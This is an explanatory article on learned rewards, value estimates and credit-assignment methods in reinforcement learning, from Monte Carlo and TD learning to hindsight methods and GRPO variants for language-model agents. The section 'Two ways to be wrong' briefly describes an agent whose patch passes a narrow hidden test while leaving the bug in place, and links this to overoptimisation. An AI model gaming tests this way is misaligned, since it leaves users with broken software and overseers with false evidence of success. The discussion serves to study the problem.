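# How reliable learned rewards and value estimates are for long-term goals

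## What are reward models, value functions and credit assignment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Developers have used it for board games, robots and energy management, and now use it to train language models that write software. The rules of chess determine the score, but no rule determines whether a language model's answer was helpful, so developers train a separate model on human judgments to supply the score. Many training methods also learn a forecast of the score still to come. Both the learned score and the forecast can be wrong, and the errors are hardest to find when the result that matters comes long after the actions that caused it.

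### One bug, three steps

For example, a language model agent might have three steps to fix a reported software bug. First, it investigates by either reproducing the bug or guessing which file is at fault. Second, it edits the code, either repairing the cause or only hiding the symptom. Third, it either runs the project's own tests and fixes any problems they reveal, or submits the changed code (the patch) immediately. It receives a score only at the end, which is 1 if a hidden set of tests passes and 0 if not.

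The **state**, s, is the situation at each step, made up of the bug report, the code and everything the agent has done so far. The **action**, a, is what the agent does next. The agent's **policy**, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A **trajectory** is one complete sequence of states and actions, from bug report to finished patch. The **horizon** is the number of steps over which results count, here three. The **reward**, r, is the number that follows each action, here 0, then 0, then 1 or 0.

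The **return** is the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, as in the bug example, a successful fix has a return of 1 from every step. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is only 0.81, because the reward is two steps ahead, and a reward a hundred steps ahead would count for less than 0.00003. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that discounting effectively ignores rewards that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. Their goal is the undiscounted total, but they discount because distant rewards add a lot of noise to the training signal. This introduces a systematic bias against slow effects.

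A **value function** gives the return to expect from a state if the agent goes on following a given policy. A second version of it fixes the next action as well, and the difference between the two is the **advantage**:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The E stands for the average over everything that could happen from there on under the policy. Since the bug fix earns either 1 or 0, each value is simply a probability of success. Suppose the agent reproduces the bug in half of its attempts and then succeeds 70% of the time, and guesses in the other half and then succeeds 30% of the time. The value of the starting state is 0.5, and reproducing the bug has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With similar invented figures for the later steps, a successful and a failed run look like this:

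| Run | Action | V before | Q of the action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Reproduces the bug | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Success | Repairs the cause | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Success | Runs the tests, corrects the patch | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Failure | Reproduces the bug | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Failure | Hides the symptom | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Failure | Hands in the patch at once | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

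The advantages in the successful run add up to 0.5, the gap between the final reward of 1 and the 0.5 expected at the start. In the failed run they add up to −0.5. The sums match the gap exactly because only the agent's choices are random in this example. In a random environment, chance events also account for part of the gap.

In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the training program has to estimate them. A **critic** is a network that learns to estimate the value function while the policy trains. It can learn from the returns of **rollouts**, which are runs of the policy from a chosen point. It can also learn from another value estimate, such as its own estimate for the next state, which is called **bootstrapping**. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely.

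### Dividing the credit

Reproducing the bug was a good move in both runs, although one of them failed. **Credit assignment** is working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome. The term comes from Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described how a single success in a game such as chess rests on a vast number of internal decisions. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) compared half a dozen later wordings of the problem and found that they agree on the informal idea, but that credit remains poorly defined mathematically. They define the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The limit on experience matters because an agent that guesses the faulty file will still succeed three times in ten, so a single success is weak evidence that the guess was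 wise.

One measure of credit, the advantage, compares an action with the policy's average behaviour. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, uses a more general measure: the expected difference in outcome between the action taken and a stated alternative, when both start from the same state and continue in the same way. The credit therefore depends on the alternative chosen. Reproducing the bug earns a credit of 0.2 compared with the agent's average behaviour, but 0.4 compared with guessing.

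Zhang also proves that a log of text, actions and outcomes is sometimes not enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the agent reproduces the bug whenever the project is installed correctly and guesses whenever it is not, and the log does not record whether the installation was correct. Then no amount of logging will show what guessing would have led to on a correct installation. Zhang's remedy is to restore the same state, including its hidden parts, and run both actions from it. Copying the conversation so far is not enough, because that does not restore the files or the machine.

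Some methods for training language models, such as GRPO, give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run the same credit. In the failed run above, this penalises reproducing the bug as heavily as hiding the symptom.

### Learning a reward from human choices

A set of tests scored the patch in the example. Tests cannot score whether the patch is readable or whether the agent explained it well, and here developers turn to a **reward model**, a model that learns, often from human judgments, to score behaviour. They usually start from a language model and alter it so that it puts out a single number. People then look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

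P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that people will prefer A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Conversely, if reviewers choose patch A over patch B three times out of four, the fitted gap is about 1.1 points. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by reducing the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs.

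The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same request. The scores also reflect only what influenced the reviewers' judgments. If a patch has a flaw that will surface in six months and no reviewer could see it, nothing in the data lowers the patch's score.

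### Judging a result and predicting one

A reward model scores how good something is. A value function predicts how well things will go from a given state, so its estimate depends on which agent continues from there. For the agent in the table, the state just after it hides the symptom has a value of 0.1. A more careful agent, which always runs the tests and usually notices the mistake, might succeed from that state 60% of the time, which would make the value 0.6. A reward model that scored the code as a finished patch would give it the same score in both cases, because the code is the same.

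The distinction shows up when a reward model scores unfinished responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models in the standard way, using only the score at the last token of a response, and then tested whether they could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. A model built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, picked the better response 92.6% of the time from the full responses and 51.1% of the time from the first halves, which is close to chance. The largest model tested reached 60.1% from the first halves.

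Nikulkov then added two terms to the training. One pulls the score at every token towards the final score, and the other penalises jumps between neighbouring tokens. The Llama model's accuracy halfway through a response rose to 84.7%, while its accuracy at the end barely changed. In one demonstration, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of the 8. The running score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. After this training, the model behaves much like a value function and could replace the critic in reinforcement learning without further training. The paper's title still somewhat overstates the result, because ordinary reward models do not contain a usable value function and even the retrained ones only approximate the expected final score. Their estimates are also based on the kind of continuation found in their training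 data, which may differ from what a new policy would write.

**Process reward models** fall between reward models and value functions. They score the intermediate steps of a piece of work, not only the final result, but researchers disagree about what a step's score should mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that it should indicate whether the step is correct, and that predicting later success should be left to value models. They found that a common way of making training labels confuses the two. Because human labels are expensive, developers have a language model complete the solution several times from each step (eight times in these experiments) and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The label therefore depends on how likely that model is to succeed from the step, so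 it can mark a wrong step as correct if the model later fixes the error, or a correct step as wrong if the model can't build on it.

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The model trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an average F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions, of 56.5. The model trained on 860,000 samples labelled by rollouts scored 40.1. The gap was widest on the hardest problems, but the rollout-trained model did better on simple school mathematics. It was also slightly better at picking the best of eight finished answers, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%. Neither model beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%, so this second test is weak evidence for either kind of label.

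*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues instead that a useful step score should predict how much the step changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer, a quantity called the advantage. The paper measures this change under a policy separate from the one being trained. It reports that searching for answers with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than searching with a model that judges only final results. If the agent rereads the bug report, it makes no error, so a correctness score would give the step full marks, while a progress score would give it roughly zero. Correctness scores are better for finding mistakes in a finished argument, but progress scores have more to recommend them for deciding which actions to encourage.

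Either kind of score is harder to build for agents than for mathematics. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) attributes this to long interactions, unpredictable responses from the environment and irreversible actions. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's data, it can't go back to an earlier step and try several continuations from there.

### Two ways to be wrong

For a long-term goal, both the reward and the value estimate need checking, because a value estimate can correctly predict a reward that doesn't measure what people want. Suppose the hidden tests try only the one input quoted in the bug report. A patch that returns the right output for that input but leaves the bug in place for all others gets the full reward, and a critic that puts its value at 1 is correct. The problem is in the reward, and a more accurate critic would only help training reach such patches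 sooner. **Overoptimisation** occurs when developers keep training against a learned reward past the point where the true outcome stops improving.

Now suppose the tests are thorough, but the critic gives the state with the hidden symptom a value of 0.6 when the true value is 0.1, a **value error** of 0.5. The critic may have set its estimate for the previous state to match, at 0.825 when the true value is 0.7. The estimated advantage of hiding the symptom is then about −0.2 instead of −0.6, so training discourages hiding it much less than it should. Comparing neighbouring estimates would not reveal the problem at the earlier state. The **Bellman error**, which is the difference between an estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, is zero there because the two wrong estimates are consistent.

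Developers can in principle detect a value error by running the policy many times from the same state and counting the successes. These rollouts cannot show whether the reward was the right one, since every rollout ends with the same tests. Checking the reward requires other evidence, such as whether users are still reporting the bug a year later. Passing the tests is a **surrogate**, a short-term measurement that stands in for a long-term outcome. Developers could instead base the reward on the outcome after a year. That reward would be much closer to what they want, but the critic would have to forecast a year ahead with very few completed cases to learn from, so its value estimates would be less reliable.

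Both problems matter more now that agents work on single tasks for hours or days, because one final score then covers far more decisions. According to Zhang, typical agent runs take 10 to more than 100 turns and often use over 100,000 tokens in total. Early signs are also a poor guide to how such runs end. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the finish, and 38 runs reached the pass mark only after the first hour.

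## How does an agent trace a late outcome to the actions that caused it?

Older methods for assigning credit either wait for the final result or pass a forecast of it back from step to step. Newer ones train a separate model to identify which actions mattered. A small invented task allows a numerical comparison of these methods.

### The key and the door

An episode, one complete run of the task, lasts 100 steps. At step 1 the agent can pick up a key, which it does half the time before training. At each of the next 98 steps it finds an apple worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. At step 100 it reaches a door, which opens and gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The expected return is 50 with the key and 49 without it. The untrained agent therefore averages 49.5, so picking up the key has an advantage of 0.5.

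The apples are worth 49 on average, but their total has a standard deviation of √(98 × 0.25), or about 4.95, across episodes. One episode therefore gives almost no evidence about the key. An episode with the key has a higher return than one without it only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. This task has both delayed effects and actions that have no influence, which Pignatelli and colleagues list among the main obstacles to credit assignment.

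### Monte Carlo returns

The simplest method is to play to the end and learn from the return that actually followed:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α(Gₜ − V(sₜ))

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. The corresponding method for training a policy, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the return:

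θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Developers usually subtract V(sₜ) from the return first, so that an action becomes more likely only when the result beats expectations.

An estimate has **bias** if it is wrong on average, and **variance** if it scatters from one episode to the next. **Monte Carlo** estimates like these have no bias and need no model of how the task works. But they have high variance, because the estimate for an action includes every reward that comes after it. The agent needs about 200 episodes with the key and 200 without for the key's effect of 1 to reach twice its standard error. With 1,000 apples in between, it would need about 2,000 of each.

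### Temporal-difference learning

The alternative to waiting for the result is bootstrapping. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, contrasted this approach with conventional methods, which compare a prediction with the actual outcome. **Temporal-difference (TD) learning** compares each prediction with the one that follows it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

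V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Suppose all the estimates start at zero. The first time the door opens, the agent raises only the estimate for the state just before it. The next time, it also slightly raises the estimate for the state before that. The door's value moves back about one step per successful episode, so it takes 99 of them to reach the state just after the key, and the estimate there is still close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate takes nearly 1,000 successful episodes to reach half of the door's value.

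Until then the estimates are biased, and over long horizons small errors can also build up as they pass from one estimate to the next. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay. In the key task, the wait grows only in proportion to the delay.

In return, each TD error contains the noise of only one apple, a standard deviation of 0.5. The critic still has to average away the rest of the noise. If the critic is a table with separate entries for having and not having the key, it must average the apples separately for each entry, so it needs about as many episodes as Monte Carlo to find the difference of 1. A critic can save episodes only by learning that apples are worth the same with or without the key, as a neural network might.

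TD learning also needs a state description that shows whether the agent has the key. If the states among the apples look the same with and without it, the critic gives them the same value, and the action that led to the door's reward gets no credit for it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a short task where the first choice decided the final reward but the states in between looked identical. An agent that bootstrapped from those states could not learn a good estimate. Using full Monte Carlo returns avoided the problem, but performance fell as the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards.

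### Eligibility traces and generalised advantage estimation

An **eligibility trace** lets a TD error update many earlier states at once. Each state has a trace e(s), which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step:

eₜ(s) = γλeₜ₋₁(s) + (1 if s = sₜ, otherwise 0)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s), for every state s

This method is called **TD(λ)**. With λ = 0 it is one-step TD learning, and with λ = 1 it amounts to Monte Carlo. *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) describes traces with λ between 0 and 1 as a way to speed up ordinary TD learning. On the key task, the door's reward now reaches the first step in the first successful episode, but with λ = 0.95 only about 0.6% of it (0.95⁹⁹) arrives. With λ = 0.99, 37% arrives.

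The trace gives more credit to recent actions, whether or not they caused the outcome. The action at step 99 gets 95% of the credit for the door, although it had no effect on the door. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that time is a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect but call it a heuristic that learning could improve on.

**Generalised advantage estimation** (GAE) applies the same weighting to the advantage instead of the value:

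Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

How well this works depends on the critic. The table shows GAE's estimate of the advantage of picking up the key, using two different critics. The true advantage is 0.5. Both critics correctly predict the reward from the apples, but the second predicts a reward of 0.5 from the door whether or not the agent has the key.

| λ | Noise from apples (standard deviation) | Average estimate, critic accounts for the key | Average estimate, critic ignores the key |
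|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising λ only adds noise when the critic is accurate. With the other critic, only λ = 1 gives the right average. At λ = 0.95, detecting the key's effect would take close to a million episodes if that critic never improved, compared with about 400 at λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues point out that setting λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is wrong, while discounting causes it however accurate the critic is. They consider bias more harmful than variance, because more data reduces variance, but an agent with biased estimates can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it has.

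In their experiments on balancing a pole and on simulated walking robots, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and the one-step estimate (λ = 0) did poorly. Those values are a sensible starting point for movement tasks, where a bad step soon leads to a fall, but the experiments are weak evidence about tasks like the key and the door, where nothing informative happens for 98 steps.

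### Return redistribution

Schulman and colleagues also point out that if developers added the change in a perfect value function to each reward, an action's whole effect on later rewards would show up immediately. RUDDER is a method for learning such a redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network with a memory (an LSTM) to read an episode step by step and predict its total return at every step. The new reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

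new rewardₜ = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

On the key task, a perfect predictor starts at 49.5 and rises to 50 when the agent picks up the key. Each apple then moves the prediction up or down by 0.5. The door doesn't change the prediction, which already includes it. The agent receives the 0.5 for the key immediately, so it can learn the key's value by averaging immediate rewards.

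The predictor has an advantage over Monte Carlo because it trains on complete episodes and its input includes the apples. It can therefore attribute part of the return to the apples and the remaining 1 to the key. But if the state at step 99 still shows the key, the network can predict the return from that state and never learn to change its prediction at step 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they feed the network the differences between neighbouring states, in which the key appears only when the agent picks it up.

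If the predictions are wrong, a correction at the end of the episode restores the original total reward, so the best policy stays the same. Errors can still produce spurious rewards before then and slow learning. The researchers also acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that training it is wasted effort when rewards are not delayed.

One of their test tasks closely resembles the key and the door. The agent makes one choice, then moves at random through a series of states that each add to a total reward it receives at the end. RUDDER learned the right choice faster than Monte Carlo at every delay tested, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a standard method for training policies, on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29. The improvement was large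 on four games that the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards, but each average score came from only three training runs.

Later methods redistribute the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that fits per-step rewards that add up to the observed total and one that spreads the total evenly over all steps. Spreading the total evenly would do little to isolate the key's effect. Every step would receive about 0.50 in an episode with the key and 0.49 in one without, and the noise from the apples would shrink by the same factor of 100 as the key's effect.

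### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues turned the question round: given that the door opened, how likely is it that the agent had picked up the key? They train a hindsight model, h, to predict the earlier action from the state at the time and a later outcome, and compare its answer with the policy's own probability:

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

The door opens only with the key, so h is 1, while the policy picks up the key half of the time. The ratio is 2. An apple gives no clue about the key, so h is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The advantage is then

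A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[Σ γᵏ (h/π − 1) rₖ]

where r̄(s) is the policy's average immediate reward and the sum runs over all later rewards. Each apple is multiplied by 0 and drops out. The door is multiplied by 1, and since it opens in half of the episodes, the average is the correct 0.5. The standard deviation also falls to 0.5, about a tenth of the apple noise. Every episode updates both actions, because the same outcome that counts in favour of picking up the key counts against leaving it.

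In the test where the middle states look identical, this method was the most robust to noise. A second version, which used the total return as the outcome, did about as well as the ordinary baseline because the total return is weak evidence of which actions the agent took. In the key task, a return of 50 raises the probability that the agent took the key only from 50% to 50.5%.

This method depends on an accurate hindsight model. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) explains that training the model is ordinary supervised learning, but leaves open how to do it efficiently from limited data. The probabilities the model should predict also change whenever the policy does. Suppose the agent has learned to pick up the key 90% of the time, but the hindsight model still gives that action a probability of 50% after seeing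 an apple. The ratio of the hindsight probability to the policy's is then 0.56 instead of 1, and the apples together contribute about −22 to the estimated advantage of picking up the key, when the true advantage is now 0.1. One remedy is to give the model the policy's current probabilities, so that it only has to learn a correction to them. Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, worked on a more stable way to estimate the ratio itself.

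### COCOA: crediting rewards instead of states

The original method used future states as outcomes, which causes a problem when the state shows whether the agent has the key. Once the agent picks up the key, every later state shows this. The hindsight probability that it picked up the key is then 1 at every apple as well as at the door, so the key gets credit for all of them. In the invented task, the estimated advantage would jump between about +50 and −49. It would average the correct 0.5, but its spread would be ten times that of the apple rewards.

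This is what REINFORCE gives when the expected return is not subtracted. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove that the state-based method becomes REINFORCE whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state, apart from a small difference in how it handles immediate rewards. Many realistic tasks come close to this condition, because a state detailed enough to act on usually contains some information about past actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues' test did not expose the problem because its middle states did not show the agent's first choice.

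Meulemans and colleagues' alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (**COCOA**), measures how much an action changed the chance of getting a particular reward, compared with the policy's average behaviour:

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here u is either the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that produced it. The update to the policy is

rₜ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Σₖ≥₁ w(sₜ, a, uₜ₊ₖ) rₜ₊ₖ

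The researchers tested COCOA on a task very similar to the invented one. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples of varying value and reaches a treasure door 100 steps away. The task was small enough to compute the true values and contributions, so they could evaluate each method separately from its learned model. With the true contributions, COCOA almost immediately learned to fetch the key, as did a method given a perfect Q function. State-based hindsight barely beat REINFORCE.

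When networks had to learn these quantities, COCOA needed fewer episodes than all the alternatives, including the one with a learned Q function. A perfect Q function is just as useful, but it is harder to learn because it has to predict the apples too. As the researchers moved the door farther away, the signal-to-noise ratio of the other methods fell while COCOA's held steady.

Using the size of the reward as the outcome fails when different objects give the same reward. In the invented task, an apple and the door can both give a reward of 1. An episode with the key contains 50 such rewards on average and one without it contains 49, so a reward of 1 again implies a 50.5% probability that the agent took the key. COCOA's estimate would be correct if the model learned that figure exactly, but telling 50.5% from 50% is as hard as comparing the returns directly. When Meulemans and colleagues gave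 one kind of apple the same value as the treasure, the version based on reward size did noticeably worse, while the version that learned to describe the objects kept working.

### R-HCA and noisy immediate rewards

COCOA uses hindsight only for later rewards. The first term of its update credits each action with the reward from the same step, as REINFORCE does. In the key task, an apple worth 1 makes whatever action the agent took at that step more likely, even though the action had no effect. The same network usually chooses the actions at every step, so 98 of these random updates can disturb what it has learned about the key.

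Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, remove the first term and start the sum at the current step:

Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Σₖ≥₀ w(sₜ, a, rₜ₊ₖ) rₜ₊ₖ

In this version, called **R-HCA**, an apple has no effect on the action taken beside it. The hindsight model also receives the number of steps between action and reward, which would let it identify the door by its position at step 100. One test had a single step and two actions whose average rewards differed by 1, under noise with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the update fell from 5.99 to 0.11 in that test.

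Ramesh and colleagues prove that, given a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA never has more variance than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks that give reward only at the end. They also construct a case where R-HCA has more variance (44.4 against 36.2) because the immediate rewards happen to offset variation in the later ones.

Their main experiment used a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The right choice gives a reward of 0.02 at the end and the wrong one gives −0.02, while every earlier step gives −0.08 or 0.12 at random. The noise in the total reward is about 18 times the difference between the two choices, compared with about five times in the key task. COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA even when both had the true hindsight model. With learned models, R-HCA learned fastest of all the methods, and COCOA also beat the standard agents with a critic at λ = 0, 0.8 and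 1. State-based hindsight did no better than those agents.

A second task varied the delay and the noise separately. The agent steered a paddle to catch a falling object, but its controls stopped working after a set number of steps. With strong noise and controls that worked for only the first 4 of 39 steps, R-HCA did well and the critic-based agent failed almost completely. This comparison somewhat favours R-HCA, because the critic-based agent used λ = 0.8, which passes back less than 0.1% of a reward over 35 steps, and the researchers did not test higher values on this task. When they reduced the noise, the critic-based agent did best at almost every delay.

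Critic-based training also clearly outperformed hindsight methods on Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent receives frequent rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that having so many reward components makes it hard for the hindsight model to identify the responsible action. Hindsight methods therefore suit tasks where long stretches of irrelevant reward separate a decision from its result. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using them only at steps where they are likely to help and using a critic for the rest, but they have not built such a system. Researchers have also adapted hindsight methods for language-model agents.

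## How is credit assigned when a language model gets one score at the end?

Developers often train a language model with a single score per attempt, such as 1 for a working patch and 0 for a broken one. The most common method gives every token in the attempt the same credit. Newer methods divide the score among the steps, but each assumes something about the task or the model that may not be true.

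### GRPO and equal credit

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, introduced **Group Relative Policy Optimization** (GRPO). It does without a critic, which for a language model is often a second network of similar size. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

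Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and every token of a failed attempt gets about −0.58. Correct steps in a failed attempt therefore get −0.58, and a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets +1.73.

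These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, so the main problem with equal credit is noise. Reproducing the bug, for example, would get positive credit on average because it raises the chance of success.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain only failures. A common response, described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), is to train only on groups with at least one success and one failure. *BLPO* (2026) instead reuses experience from other tasks and earlier training updates, so a group of failures can still provide a signal.

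### Why longer runs make equal credit cruder

Zhang compares the typical length of an attempt in several common tests:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks and online shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
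| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one software-repair experiment, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. GRPO would assign the same credit to every token the agent wrote in such an attempt.

How much this matters depends on how much each decision affects the outcome. If a decision raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%, about 11 attempts with each choice are enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, about 20,000 attempts are needed for each. A run of 100 turns can include many such small decisions.

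Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but later cautions that no such multiplier holds in general. The noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. Some direct evidence of harm comes from RAGEN, a training system whose agents settled into repeating safe actions when they received only a score for the whole attempt. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring the steps.

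### Comparing attempts from the same point

One way to get a finer signal is to find moments when several attempts reach the same situation and compare what happened next. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, GiGPO. Suppose three attempts in WebShop, a simulated online shop, reach the same page of search results, and the first item is the right one. With invented outcomes and a discount factor of 0.95, the comparison looks like this:

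| Action on the results page | What happens next | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the first item | Buys it two steps later | 0.90 | +0.81 |
| Clicks the second item | Goes back and buys the first item, four steps later | 0.81 | +0.60 |
| Opens the next page | Buys the wrong item | 0 | −1.41 |

GiGPO standardises the returns within this small group, as GRPO does for whole attempts, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage with a fixed weight. It needs no critic or extra attempts, but it needs situations to recur. Recurrence is common in a shop with a limited number of pages but probably rare in software repair, where a few edits make every attempt's files different.

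The second click in the table was a mistake that the agent later corrected, yet it gets +0.60. *PTGPO* (2026) objects that comparing final results from a shared state can confuse the effect of an action with that of later decisions. More visits to the same page would average out the later decisions, but groups are usually small.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Depth Before Breadth* by running the agent several times from each point it reaches. They credit the steps before that point for how often the continuations succeed, and compare each continuation only with others from the same point. In the bug example, reproducing the bug would get about +0.2, its true advantage. A failed continuation would get about −0.7, because 70% of continuations from that point succeed. A failed attempt can therefore get positive credit for its correct first step, but all the steps after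 the branching point still get the same credit.

This method requires software that can return the agent to a chosen point. It also needs examples of successful runs, because training starts near the end of those runs and gradually moves the starting point back.

### Mixing credit for the attempt and the step

Step comparisons are also noisy when attempts show the same page but have different histories. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes GACA, which changes the balance between the two kinds of credit from step to step:

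advantage = (1 − λ) × attempt advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how surprising the agent's response was compared with the average for that attempt. A response is more surprising when the model gave its words a lower probability. The step comparison determines 75% of the credit for a response of average surprise, and all of the credit for one at least twice as surprising.

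GACA assumes that surprising responses tend to occur where the choice of action matters. But unusual wording can make a response surprising even when the agent would have taken the same action anyway. The mathematical argument for the method therefore assumes that variation in wording is limited and that different actions lead to different results.

The researchers tested the assumption on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 96.9% of tasks with GACA, compared with 93.1% with the best fixed mix and 88.5% when they shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt. The drop after shuffling suggests the scores contain useful information. The lead over a fixed mix is less certain, because GACA's figure comes from a single training run and GRPO's results on this test had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between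 runs.

### Letting the model judge its actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment compares an action's probability once the outcome is known with its original probability under the policy. The hindsight probability is difficult to estimate when an action can be any piece of text, and *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies this as the main practical obstacle. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with the agent's own language model. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and calculates the model's new probability for each action taken. This step takes only about 8.3% of training time because the model generates no new text.

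HCAPO then divides each probability by the average for the same run:

ρₜ = hindsight probability of action t / average hindsight probability in the run

It limits extreme ratios, multiplies each ratio by the discounted final reward and standardises the results across the group. It then multiplies each standardised result by a fixed weight and adds the product to GRPO's advantage.

The original theory divides an action's hindsight probability by the policy's own probability for that action. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability in the run, which can change which actions get credit. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.95 both before and after the model learns the outcome. The correct ratio is 1, because the outcome gives no evidence about the action. A decisive action rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so its correct ratio is 3. If the average hindsight probability in the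 run is 0.8, HCAPO gives the routine action 1.19 and the decisive one 0.75. It therefore favours actions that are probable in hindsight, regardless of how probable they were beforehand.

HCAPO also does little for correct steps in failed attempts. If failure earns a reward of 0, multiplying it by any ratio still gives 0, so the hindsight term can't distinguish good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may evaluate their actions poorly, and that a prompt that reveals the outcome differs from the prompts the model normally receives.

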